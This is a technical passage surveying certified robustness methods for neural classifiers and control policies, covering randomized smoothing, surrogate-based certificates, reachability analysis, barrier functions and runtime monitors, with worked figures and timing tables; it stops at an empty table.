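If the surrogate predicts 0.90 and δ is 0.16, the calculation uses 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 0.64σ. If δ is 0.44, the difference is 0.46, which is below one half, so there is no certificate.

The size of δ depends heavily on how many errors the developer will accept. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues allow the lower limit to be wrong on 25% of inputs for both RRISE and the sampling methods, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. The table gives the offset at four error rates and, in brackets, the largest radius RRISE could certify with that offset if the surrogate predicted a unanimous vote.

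| Dataset | 25% errors | 10% errors | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.07 (1.5σ) | 0.28 (0.6σ) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 (2.1σ) | 0.14 (1.1σ) | 0.22 (0.8σ) | 0.40 (0.3σ) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.10 (1.3σ) | 0.33 (0.4σ) | 0.45 (0.1σ) | 0.66 (none) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 (1.0σ) | 0.44 (0.2σ) | 0.57 (none) | 0.76 (none) |

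At an error rate of 1%, RRISE cannot certify any image from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Sampling avoids this problem because it needs only a few more copies to reach a lower error rate. RRISE's 25% limit applies to all inputs together, so the errors may fall mostly on the inputs it certifies. If it certifies a third of them, most of those certificates could use an inflated vote share without violating the guarantee.

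Park and colleagues report that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of sampling in certified accuracy, with the largest gap on CIFAR-100 (33.91% against 34.75%). They define certified accuracy to count only images that the method classifies correctly and for which q − δ is above one half, so it should fall as δ rises. But the CIFAR-100 result is 33.91% at every δ from 0.16 to 0.76, even though no image can qualify at 0.76. The figure therefore seems to be the surrogate's ordinary accuracy. It suggests that the surrogate predicts the winner of the vote well, but the figure is poor evidence of how many images RRISE can certify.

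### When RRISE repays its preparation

Running the vote on the training images accounts for almost all of the computation in the preparation. With 50,000 images and 10,000 copies of each, it takes 500 million passes. Every later certificate saves nearly 10,000 passes, so the break-even point of 50,000 to 100,000 inputs given earlier is the number of training images in each dataset. For ImageNet, the break-even point would be about 1.28 million inputs.

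In a fairer comparison, with methods that adjust the number of copies to the input, RRISE breaks even only after 165,000 to 425,000 inputs at the 5% settings, depending on the dataset and method. Park and colleagues quote two of these break-even points next to the number of passes for the stricter 1% settings, but the points match only the 5% settings. At the 1% settings, RRISE would break even on CIFAR-10 after about 69,000 to 85,000 inputs.

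The preparation could probably be much shorter. Park and colleagues reported that the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.38% when they trained it on votes from 500 copies, compared with 70.26% for 10,000. Using 500 copies would cut the 500 million passes to 25 million. Training the surrogate would then no longer be negligible, since about 150 passes through the data add roughly 20 million more, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the original. These accuracy figures have the same problem as the earlier ones, so the effect on the certificates is uncertain.

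### Does the guarantee hold when an attacker chooses the input?

RRISE's guarantee does not cover inputs that an attacker has chosen. The proof assumes that each new input comes at random from the same source as the calibration images, in which case the surrogate will be overconfident about as often as it was during calibration. An attacker can instead search for the inputs on which the surrogate is most overconfident.

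The search may be easy, because the surrogate is a neural network that runs once on the input without noise and is trained without attacks. PGD could look for a small change to a picture that makes the surrogate predict "dog" with a share of 0.99, even though a real vote on the changed picture would still favour "cat". RRISE would then report a wrong answer with a large certified radius. The proof does not rule out such an attack, but how often it would succeed is unknown, because Park and colleagues evaluated RRISE on ordinary test images.

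A correct certificate for the unaltered image does not protect the deployed system either. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier would assign the same class anywhere within the radius, but the deployed system runs the surrogate, which may classify the altered image differently.

When a certificate comes from sampling, the lower limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, whatever picture an attacker chooses, provided that they cannot predict the noise. This is because the error comes from the noise, which the program draws after the attacker has settled on an input. (The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, as rounding errors can invalidate a certificate.) The thousands of passes therefore provide a guarantee for each individual input.

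Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that attacked inputs do not come from the same source as the calibration set, and their method, ProxC, allows for the difference. ProxC takes the class the network predicts most often on 50 noisy copies of the input. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and certifies the input if the score for that class is above a threshold.

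To set the threshold, the program runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 calibration inputs. Only inputs that fail the certificate affect the choice, because approving one that passes cannot be a mistake. The program picks the lowest threshold at which it rarely approves an input that failed.

The single noisy copy is what makes the guarantee work under attack. The chance of approval is an average over the noise, so the smoothing formula limits how much an attacker can raise it by moving the input. If the target is at most 5% false approvals under attack, the rate on unaltered inputs has to be no higher than

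Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for a radius of 0.5 and 0.08% for a radius of 0.75. The same argument does not apply to RRISE, because its surrogate runs on the input without noise.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ProxC certified 56% of images with 51 passes each, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000. The gap widens quickly with the radius. At 0.5, ProxC certified 29% and smoothing 55%, and at 0.75 ProxC certified nothing. ProxC would need to establish a rate of 0.08% at 0.75, but with 500 calibration inputs it cannot establish one below about 0.2%.

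More computation during calibration allows ProxC to certify larger radii. On a vision transformer, a version that ran the model on 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input certified 39% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 60% for ordinary smoothing, and certification still took a single pass. ProxC can also serve as a filter, with full sampling used only for the images it rejects. On the original network at a radius of 0.14, this certified 72% of images with an average of 829 passes. Smoothing alone certified slightly fewer, partly because ProxC wrongly certifies a few images.

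The guarantee is still an average over inputs. With a 5% rate of false certificates, a controller making 20 decisions a second could receive one every second on average, and the errors could be concentrated in a rare class or an unusual situation. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. Their proof also assumes that the attacker alters an ordinary input by at most r. The guarantee does not cover someone placing an unfamiliar object in front of the camera, because that changes the underlying scene.

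## Why does certifying a sequence of decisions cost more than certifying each one?

An attack on one of a policy's decisions can affect everything that follows. By altering one camera frame, an attacker can make a delivery robot turn left at a junction instead of right. The robot then spends the rest of the run in a different corridor, even if the attacker never alters another frame.

A certificate for a sequence of decisions has to cover every sequence an attacker could cause, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the horizon. A program can check these sequences one by one, which soon takes too much computation, or cover them all with a single bound, which usually gets looser as the horizon grows.

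### Action, reward and safety certificates

An action certificate covers a single decision, and a reward certificate covers the total reward over H steps. A safety certificate guarantees that no run from a given set of starting states reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision.

Action certificates are sometimes enough to guarantee the reward. Wu and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, if every action along a run has a certified radius above ε, the attacker cannot change any action, so the total reward stays the same. But certificates for 499 out of 500 steps do not guarantee this, because one changed action can lead to uncertified states. Chance events in the environment can also lead to such states.

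When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, almost any alteration to the input changes the action slightly, so a certificate can only limit the size of the change. These small changes can add up over many steps. Suppose a certificate guarantees that no alteration can change a car's sideways speed by more than 0.1 metres a second at any step. If each step lasts 50 ms, it moves the car at most 5 mm off course, but after 200 steps, or ten seconds, the car could be a metre off course and out of its lane. The policy might correct the drift, but the single-step proofs do not guarantee that it will.

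A certified action can also be a bad one. A policy that always chooses "forward" has an unlimited certified radius at every state, including states where moving forward hits a wall.

### Certifying each action

CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, has a separate algorithm for each of three guarantees. The simplest, CROP-LoAct, certifies single actions by randomized smoothing. It works with policies that score each available action by the total future reward they expect from it. The program adds noise to the observation 10,000 times, averages each action's score, and takes the action with the highest average. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the certified radius is

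r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

where q₁ is a lower confidence limit on the best action's average score and q₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The limits come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 samples and a 5% error rate, each limit lies 0.012 from the measured average. If two actions score 0.60 and 0.50, the program uses 0.588 and 0.512, and the radius is about 0.10σ. If their scores differ by less than 0.024, there is no certificate.

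At 10,000 forward passes per decision, a 500-step episode takes 5 million passes. Wu and colleagues needed between 2 and 9 seconds for 10,000 passes, depending on how busy their servers were, so one episode took between 17 and 75 minutes. The certificate applies only to actions chosen from the averaged scores, so the deployed policy also needs 10,000 passes for every decision.

Their results for Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, show why action certificates predict the outcome poorly. The certified radius was small while the ball moved towards the opponent and rose sharply as the ball returned to the policy's paddle, so an attacker could change the action most easily when it hardly mattered. Counting the steps without a certificate would make this policy look more fragile than it is, and in another task the same count could miss the one step that matters.

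### Certifying the total reward from whole runs

CROP-GRE treats an entire episode as a single input to smooth. It simulates 10,000 episodes, adds fresh noise to every observation, and records each episode's total reward. With 500 steps per episode, this again takes 5 million forward passes, plus 5 million simulator steps. Most of these experiments finished within three hours. In operation, the policy adds noise to each observation once and makes one forward pass per decision, which takes far less computation than averaging 10,000 scores.

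The horizon enters through the size of the attack. If the attacker alters each of H observations by ε in the ℓ2 norm, all the alterations together have a length of √(H × ε²), or ε√H. The smoothing formula for classifiers then carries over with ε√H in place of the distance r. To bound the p-th percentile of the reward under attack, the program looks up a lower percentile p′ of the noisy runs without an attack:

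p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ )

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. With H = 500, √H is about 22.4, so at ε = 0.05σ the percentile shifts by 1.12 standard deviations and p′ is 13%. The median reward under attack is therefore at least the 13th percentile of the reward without an attack.

The table gives p′ for several values of ε and the fewest runs needed for any bound at 95% confidence. Many runs are needed when p′ is small because at least one has to fall below the percentile.

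| ε | Percentile p′ that bounds the median | Fewest runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02σ | 33% | 8 |
| 0.05σ | 13% | 22 |
| 0.10σ | 1.3% | 235 |
| 0.15σ | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| 0.20σ | 0.0004% | 770,000 |
| 0.30σ | 0.000000001% | 300 billion |

With 10,000 runs, the largest certifiable ε is about 0.15σ, and the certified reward at that ε is the lowest reward in all the runs. Doubling ε would take nearly 10¹² runs, or about 30,000 years at 10,000 runs every three hours.

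A shorter horizon allows a much larger ε. With the same 10,000 runs, ε can be 3.4σ for one decision, 1.1σ for ten and 0.15σ for 500, but only 0.03σ for the 12,000 decisions of a ten-minute drive. A larger σ would also allow a larger ε, but the policy has to perform well with that much noise. Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost every policy they tested on Pong, which limits ε to less than 0.005. On Freeway, a road-crossing game, the most robust policies still did well with σ = 1.0, which allows an ε of 0.15.

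The median is also a weak guarantee, because half of the attacked runs may do worse. With the same number of runs, the reward that 99% of attacked runs achieve can be bounded only if ε is at most 0.05σ. A bound on the average reward is looser still, because it subtracts about 0.8 × ε√H/σ times the full range of possible rewards. With 500 steps, it guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.056σ. Wu and colleagues call this bound too loose for practical use.

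CROP-GRE also fails to cover an adaptive attacker, who chooses each alteration after seeing how the earlier noise affected the run. Wu and colleagues credit Kumar, Levine and Feizi with a smoothing certificate that does. In that certificate, the attacker has one budget for the whole episode instead of ε at every step. A total ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly over 500 steps, allows an alteration of only 0.045 per step.

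### Giving more weight to bad runs

A policy can have a good average reward and still fail badly now and then. Certificates for the average or the median may miss this. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, certify a risk-sensitive measure called exponential utility instead:

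U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(βX) ]

X is the total reward of a run, and β is a negative number that sets how heavily bad runs count. Suppose one policy always scores 10 and another scores 20 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 10, but with β = −0.2 the first has a utility of 10 and the second 3.4.

The program first simulates a small number of noisy runs without an attack and uses them to solve an optimisation problem with two unknowns. It then simulates a larger number of runs to calculate the bound at 99% confidence. As with CROP-GRE, the computation is therefore proportional to the number of episodes times their length, and the optimisation adds little.

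To make the problem solvable, Li and colleagues consider every way of shifting probability between runs up to a certain amount, which includes everything the attacker can do and much that they cannot. For ℓ1 attacks, the share of probability that can move from good runs to bad ones is

2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1

On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the experiments used σ = 0.05 and values of ε up to 1. The share is 68% at ε = 0.1 and 95% at ε = 0.2, so over most of that range the ℓ1 bound cannot be much better than the worst reward a noisy run might produce.

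Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, so the formula does not contain H. They argue that this still captures long-term effects, since the first action influences everything after it. Kumar and colleagues had shown that, for their certificate, an attacker with a fixed total budget can be treated as using all of it on the first step. Li and colleagues assume this for exponential utility instead of proving it. Their result does not cover an attacker who can alter every observation by the full ε.

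Their experiments also tested whether training a policy to avoid risk improves its certificate. It generally did, especially at large ε, but only up to a point. On Lunar Lander, the certified bounds improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

The simpler task of deciding when to repair a machine that gradually wears out suggests why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then so far above the threshold that a small error in the wear reading rarely changes the decision. If the threshold is too low, though, the policy pays for unnecessary repairs. The improvement at large ε may also have a simpler explanation, which is that when the bound is close to the worst possible run, a policy whose worst runs are less bad will have a better bound.

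### Searching every run an attacker could cause

CROP-LoRE provides the strongest guarantee of the three CROP algorithms, a lower bound on the total reward of every attacked run from a given starting state. It smooths the policy at each state as CROP-LoAct does, but calculates a radius for every alternative action, not just the runner-up. It can then use these radii to list the actions that an attacker with a given ε might cause.

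The program starts at the first state and simulates each possible action, then does the same at each state that follows, building a tree of runs. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified value. Once the tree for one ε is complete, the program raises ε to the next value at which another action becomes possible and adds the new branches. The environment must be deterministic, and the simulator must be able to return to an earlier state to try a different action.

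If two actions are possible at every step, a ten-step tree has up to 1,023 states, and smoothing them takes about 10 million forward passes. A 20-step tree has about a million states and takes 10 billion passes. For 200 steps, the number of possible runs is about 10⁶⁰. With five actions, as in the Highway driving simulator, even a ten-step tree can have 2.4 million states, which would take 56 days at two seconds per state.

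Actual trees are much smaller, because at a small ε most states allow only one action. Wu and colleagues also pruned the search. If no reward can be negative, a branch whose total reward has already reached that of the lowest-scoring complete run found so far cannot lower the minimum, so the program drops it. To make this possible in one game, they changed the scoring so that losing a point carried no penalty.

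Even so, the searches took from a few hours to five days, and Wu and colleagues had to shorten the horizon. They used 200 steps for the Atari games Pong and Freeway, compared with 500 for the other two algorithms. They used only ten steps for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and for Highway, while the other algorithms used 200 for CartPole and 30 for Highway. They explain that rewards in these two tasks are frequent. This probably means that a branch reaches the lowest known total only near the end of the run, when stopping it saves little computation.

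| Algorithm | What it certifies | Steps (Atari / CartPole / Highway) | Reported time | Passes per decision in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP-LoAct | Each action along a run | 500 / 200 / 30 | 2.5–12.5 hours for ten Atari episodes | 10,000 |
| CROP-GRE | Average or percentile of the total reward | 500 / 200 / 30 | Mostly under 3 hours | 1 |
| CROP-LoRE | Lowest total reward from one starting state | 200 / 10 / 10 | A few hours to 5 days | 10,000 |

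The extra computation produces a tighter bound. Over a wide range of ε, the certified minimum equaled the reward the policy earned under a PGD attack, so no higher bound was possible. On Pong, however, the search could certify a reward above zero only for small ε.

### Confidence over many states

Each time the program smooths a state, there is a small chance that misleading sampled scores make the radius too large. One such error anywhere in the tree can invalidate the certificate. If the error rate is 5% per state and the attacker can affect N states, the confidence in the whole result is 0.95ᴺ. This falls below 50% at 14 states and is about 0.004% at 200.

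Wu and colleagues give this formula and argue that N is usually small because attackers can alter only a few steps in practice. That may be true of some real attacks, but their definition lets the attacker alter every observation, so a certificate against that attacker needs a confidence level that holds over the whole run.

The program can fix this by taking about three times as many samples. To keep the total error rate at 5% over 500 states, it can allow each state an error rate of 0.05/500, or 0.01%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed for the same precision is proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the error rate. Lowering α from 5% to 0.01% raises ln(1/α) from 3.0 to 9.2, so the program needs roughly 31,000 samples per state instead of 10,000. Even for a tree with a million states, it would need only about 56,000 per state. The program must set a maximum number of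 states before it starts, because the tree's final size isn't known in advance.

Whole-run certificates avoid this problem because they make only one statistical claim about the 10,000 total rewards.

### Following the policy and its surroundings together

Reachability analysis can prove that a robot will never hit something from any of a range of starting positions, which none of the CROP algorithms does, but it needs the equations that govern the robot's motion. It begins with a set of possible starting states and computes limits on the actions the network could choose in that set. It then uses the equations to compute a set containing every possible next state, and repeats both steps until the end of the horizon. If none of the sets overlaps with an unsafe region, the policy is safe over that horizon.

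Each computed set usually includes some states that the robot cannot reach, and the next step starts from this enlarged set. Suppose the state is a number between −1 and 1, the policy chooses an action of minus half the state, and the next state is the sum of the two. The state then halves at every step and is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Simple interval arithmetic, however, uses only the ranges of the state (−1 to 1) and the action (−0.5 to 0.5). It gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state because it combines a state of 1 with an action of 0.5, which the policy would choose only at −1. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58.

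Modern tools track how the action depends on the state, which would remove the error in this example. In real systems, nonlinear equations of motion and neurons that could be either active or inactive still add some error at each step. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately.

Recent running times come from an annual competition for these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 control tasks, all on the same hardware. The table shows results for three of the tools on some of the tasks.

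| Task | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor (a small drone) | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
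| CartPole | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |

Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes accounts for many of the long run times. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach used 72 boxes for the double pendulum, and it found a proof for the quadrotor only after reducing each starting range to a hundredth of its original width. On the navigation task, CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the controller with ordinary training and 25 for the robust one, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

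For spacecraft docking, simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which allows higher speeds at greater distances and so has a curved boundary. For CartPole, they suggest that frequent control steps loosen the bounds. The controller acts every 20 ms, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

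Showing that a controller is unsafe is much easier than proving it safe, because one unsafe run is enough. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 2 to 7 seconds to show that an airplane controller breaks its safety rule.

These times are for much easier problems than certifying a camera-based policy. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and they always observe the true state. An attacker who could alter every observation would widen the range of possible actions at each step, so the computed sets would grow faster. The longest horizon in the table is 500 steps, compared with 12,000 for the ten-minute drive.

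A safety certificate also depends on the control period, which is the time between updates to the controller's action. When a tool called immrax analysed a single pendulum as if its controller updated the action continuously instead of every 50 ms, the controller failed a test that it passes at 50 ms. A proof for one control period therefore may not hold if the controller runs faster or slower than planned.

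### Learning the dynamics

In reinforcement learning, the equations of motion are often unavailable because the simulator just returns the next state. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that trains a second network to predict the next state and reward. CAROL then computes bounds through the policy and this learned model, step by step, to find the lowest reward an attacker could cause.

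In a small example, the state starts at 1 and the policy's action equals the state it observes. The reward is the sum of the state and the action, and the next state is that sum plus noise that averages to zero. Without an attack, the expected rewards are 2 and 4, for a total of 6.

Now suppose the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The first action is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state are each at least 1.5. If the state is 1.5, the attacker can make the policy observe 1, which gives a second reward of 2.5 and a total of 4. Over three steps, the total is 14 without an attack and can be as low as 8.5 with one. The attacker can therefore reduce the total reward by 0.5 over one step, 2 over two and 5.5 over three. The attack itself causes these losses, and any looseness in the bounds would add to them.

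During training, CAROL penalises the policy when the gap between its ordinary reward and its lowest possible reward is too large. It computes this gap only one step ahead, using interval bounds. An interval bound takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so bounding one step through both networks takes about four. At that rate, a ten-step reward bound would take about 40 passes, compared with the millions that CROP uses. For the final certificates, Yang and colleagues used CROWN, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

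CAROL is therefore limited more by how quickly its bounds become useless than by computation. Yang and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They trained the policies against attacks of 0.05 or 0.075 in the ℓ∞ norm, but their main certificates are for attacks of 1/255, or about 0.004, because the errors build up over long runs. Even at that size, CAROL no longer gave good certificates at ten steps (1% of an episode) for Ant, a four-legged robot, or at 20 steps (2%) for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

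The policies did much better in actual attacks over whole episodes. At the full attack size of 0.05, CAROL's Ant policy earned an average reward of 5,362, compared with 406 for a policy trained with the same learning method but without the robustness penalty. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, a rival method with no whole-run certificate earned 4,444, compared with CAROL's 3,774. A policy with a short certified horizon is therefore not necessarily fragile, but these results cover only one kind of attack and do not guarantee robustness.

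The learned model adds uncertainty. Yang and colleagues chose an error margin that holds for 90% of the model's predictions. If errors are independent across steps, all the predictions stay within the margin in only 35% of ten-step runs and 12% of 20-step runs. Their theorem accounts for this by subtracting a correction that grows with the horizon, but their main results report certified rewards without subtracting it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than those results suggest, especially at longer horizons.

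### Proving one step for every safe state

A proof of safety doesn't have to follow the policy step by step. In the interval example, any state between −1 and 1 leads to another state between −1 and 1. Proving this once is enough to show that a state that starts in that range never leaves it, however long the policy runs.

A barrier function applies the same idea to more complicated systems. It assigns a number to every state, with positive numbers marking a safe region. If every starting state has a positive number, and every step from a positive state leads to another positive state, the policy stays safe however many steps it takes. The proof has to include every action that an attacker could cause by altering an observation.

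The horizon no longer matters, but the proof has to cover the entire safe region instead of a small set of states around one run. Someone also has to find a suitable function, which for complex robots is often another neural network that needs its own proof. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the work of verification without removing it. The single-step proof can still require a verifier to split a large region into a great many parts, but a developer can complete the proof once, before deployment.

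## Can a certificate be computed before the next action is due?

For a policy with a handful of inputs, a program can compute worst-case bounds in one or two milliseconds, well within a 50 ms control period. For a policy that takes camera images as input, the methods that scale to large networks usually take far too long. Some robots do not need a certificate at every step, because a proof completed before deployment covers the states they will reach.

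### When a proof made beforehand is enough

Certificates for recorded camera frames do not cover the new frames a robot will receive. A proof for a whole region of states, like the ones for ACAS Xu or for a barrier function, avoids this problem because no new proof has to be computed during operation as long as the robot stays in that region. But the proof applies only to one fixed policy, with one control period and one model of the surroundings.

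A statistical guarantee made beforehand has similar limits. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which the developer runs the finished controller through fresh episodes and counts the unsafe ones. If at most 1 of 100 episodes is unsafe, or at most 8 of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe episodes is no higher than 5%. Any later update to the policy voids the certificate, so it does not cover a robot that keeps learning.

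Certifying a robot during operation is useful when no earlier proof covers the states it reaches, for example because its camera input is too large or its surroundings have changed. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) points out that it can also take less work than a proof for every state. If a program checks a condition on a grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions, it has to check a trillion points, but checking only the robot's path at the same spacing takes about 100. However, the program has to check those points before the robot reaches them.

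### Smoothing inside a 50 ms control period

In the illustrative controller, 1,000 forward passes take up the whole control period. CROP uses 10,000 passes for one decision, which would take 500 ms. In that time, the controller should have acted ten times, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second would have moved ten metres.

The delay is the same even if nobody reads the certificate, because a smoothed policy needs the noisy copies to choose its action. RRISE would need only one pass, but its guarantee does not cover inputs an attacker has chosen.

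The table shows what a smoothed policy could certify with fewer copies. The third and fourth columns apply to CROP's averaged action scores, with a 5% error rate for each limit. The last column applies to a policy that takes a vote, with a total error rate of 5% over the 12,000 decisions of a ten-minute drive.

| Noisy copies | Time | Smallest lead that gives a certificate | Radius for scores of 0.60 and 0.50 | Radius for a unanimous vote |
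|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 ms | 0.245 | none | 1.19σ |
| 1,000 | 50 ms | 0.077 | 0.03σ | 2.25σ |
| 10,000 | 500 ms | 0.024 | 0.10σ | 3.03σ |

With 100 copies, the controller can certify clear-cut decisions and have 45 ms left for everything else. It gets no certificate when two actions score almost the same. Using 1,000 copies would let it certify some of these decisions, but would take up the entire period and leave no time to read the sensors.

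If a robot produces its actions in chunks, each chunk would have to last 500 ms, or ten actions, to leave time to process 10,000 copies. The robot would then start the last action of a chunk 950 ms after the observation it is based on. The certificate would cover alterations to that observation, but not later changes in the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### The slowest decision sets the limit

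As with the verifiers' running times, the worst case matters here, not just the average. *Physical AI* gives a timing condition that separately limits the longest computation, the longest wait for other programs and the largest variation in starting time. The sum of the three must fit within the deadline. If smoothing with 900 copies takes 45 ms and another program can occupy the GPU for 10 ms, a controller with a deadline shorter than 55 ms will sometimes be late.

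*Physical AI* also warns that the slowest run in a benchmark is not necessarily an upper limit on computation time. If a developer times 10,000 independent decisions and none is late, the true rate of late decisions could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At 20 decisions a second, that would be about one late decision every three minutes.

Smoothing has an advantage over branch and bound when there is a deadline, because it uses a fixed number of passes. If a program stops branch and bound early, say after 30 ms, the controller has no certificate and needs a fallback.

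### CARRL: choosing the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used fast bounds to choose actions. Their method, CARRL, uses a network that estimates the total future reward, or value, of each available action. Normally the robot takes the action with the highest value at the state it observes. CARRL instead computes a lower bound on each action's value over all possible true states within ε of the observation, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

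Suppose a robot observes a person ahead, and its network gives "straight on" a value of 0.9 and "left" a value of 0.7. If the person could be slightly closer than they appear, the value of "straight on" might be as low as 0.1, while "left" is worth at least 0.6. The ordinary policy would go straight on, but CARRL turns left because that action has the higher lower bound. CARRL also computes upper bounds. If these show that no action can be worth more than 0.95, it certifies that "left" is at most 0.35 worse than the best action for the person's true position.

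The bounds come from Fast-Lin, a linear relaxation like the one in the earlier hand-worked proof. The result is a linear formula in the inputs, so the program can calculate its lowest value over the region directly, without search or splitting. The developer can also set a different ε for each input. This matters for a robot because its inputs may include distances, angles and speeds, and some may be known exactly.

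Everett and colleagues measured CARRL's running time on one desktop processor. In CartPole, which has four inputs and a network with two layers of four neurons, a decision took 0.68 ms with CARRL and 0.24 ms without it. In a collision-avoidance task with 11 possible headings and two layers of 64 neurons, the times were 1.85 ms with CARRL and 0.30 ms without it. The standard deviation in the second task was 1.62 ms, so some decisions took much longer than average, but a 50 ms period leaves plenty of time.

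CARRL helped against actual attacks. In CartPole, an attack of size 0.075 cut the ordinary policy's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. In the collision task, CARRL reduced collisions, but its reward dropped sharply when ε rose above about 0.2. With ε = 2, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

In the collision task, Everett and colleagues tried a method that takes more computing time but gives tighter bounds. For ε below 0.1, it chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time.

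CARRL's speed depends on the small size of these problems. Fast-Lin takes up to 200 ms, or four control periods, to check one image for a handwritten-digit classifier. Everett and colleagues expect that a GPU version could handle larger policies in real time, but they did not test this. They also ran CARRL on Pong, where the input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, but did not use the bounds. Their attacker could only move the ball down by up to seven pixels, so the program tried each possible ball position, which took at most a handful of passes. This would not work against an attacker who can change any pixel, because there would be too many possibilities to try.

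The certificate limits only the loss in value estimated by the robot's network, and those estimates may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that the network has learned the values perfectly, and they suggest that very cautious actions break this assumption by taking the robot into states unlike those the network was trained on.

### Acting without a certificate

A classifier can abstain and leave the decision to a person, but a controller has to send some command, even if only to stay still. Everett and colleagues note that most papers on certifying classifiers do not discuss what to do when a decision is sensitive to small changes.

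The easiest option is to carry out the uncertified action, which keeps the task going but leaves the robot unprotected at that step. Another option is to stop, which is a sensible default for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a car in the fast lane and impossible for an aeroplane in flight.

Another option is to become more cautious. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes a controller that chooses among several safety margins. At each step it uses the smallest margin that currently has a valid certificate, or the largest margin if none does. The robot therefore always has an action available, but it is slower or less efficient without a certificate. This is a good design where extra caution is harmless, but a car that keeps leaving a larger gap may eventually have no room to move.

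Henzinger and colleagues describe a third approach, the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller can override the main policy. The main policy can then be large and unverified, but the developer has to prove that the backup is safe and that it takes over early enough. If a car needs three seconds to stop, for example, taking over two seconds before a collision is too late.

### A monitor that warns in time

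The runtime monitor of Henzinger and colleagues addresses this timing problem. It starts with a neural network barrier function that may not have been fully verified. While the robot runs, the monitor computes the set of states the robot could reach in the near future and checks whether the barrier conditions hold throughout that set. If they fail anywhere, it triggers the fallback.

Let h be the time the fallback needs and T the control period. If the monitor takes less than T to check every state reachable within 2T + h, the theorem guarantees a warning at least h before the robot enters a part of the state space where the barrier conditions fail.

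With a 50 ms period and a car that needs three seconds to stop, the monitor has to check 3.1 seconds ahead. The extra 100 ms covers 50 ms for the check to run and another 50 ms during which the car relies on that result until the next one arrives. At that point, the car must still have three seconds left to stop. The program also has to check the first 3.05 seconds before the car sets off.

A developer can accommodate checks that take longer than one period by having the program run several at once and look further ahead. A check that takes ten periods, for example, would have to cover 11T + h, or 3.55 seconds for the car. But the set of reachable states grows with the time covered, which makes each check slower and false alarms more common.

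Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite and has to stay within its line of sight. The state has three position and three velocity values, and the controller acts every 100 ms. The table gives the time for a full proof of each barrier network and the monitor's average time per step with a 20-second lookahead. Where only some runs produced warnings, it gives separate averages for runs without and with them.

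| Barrier network | Full proof beforehand | Monitor, 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
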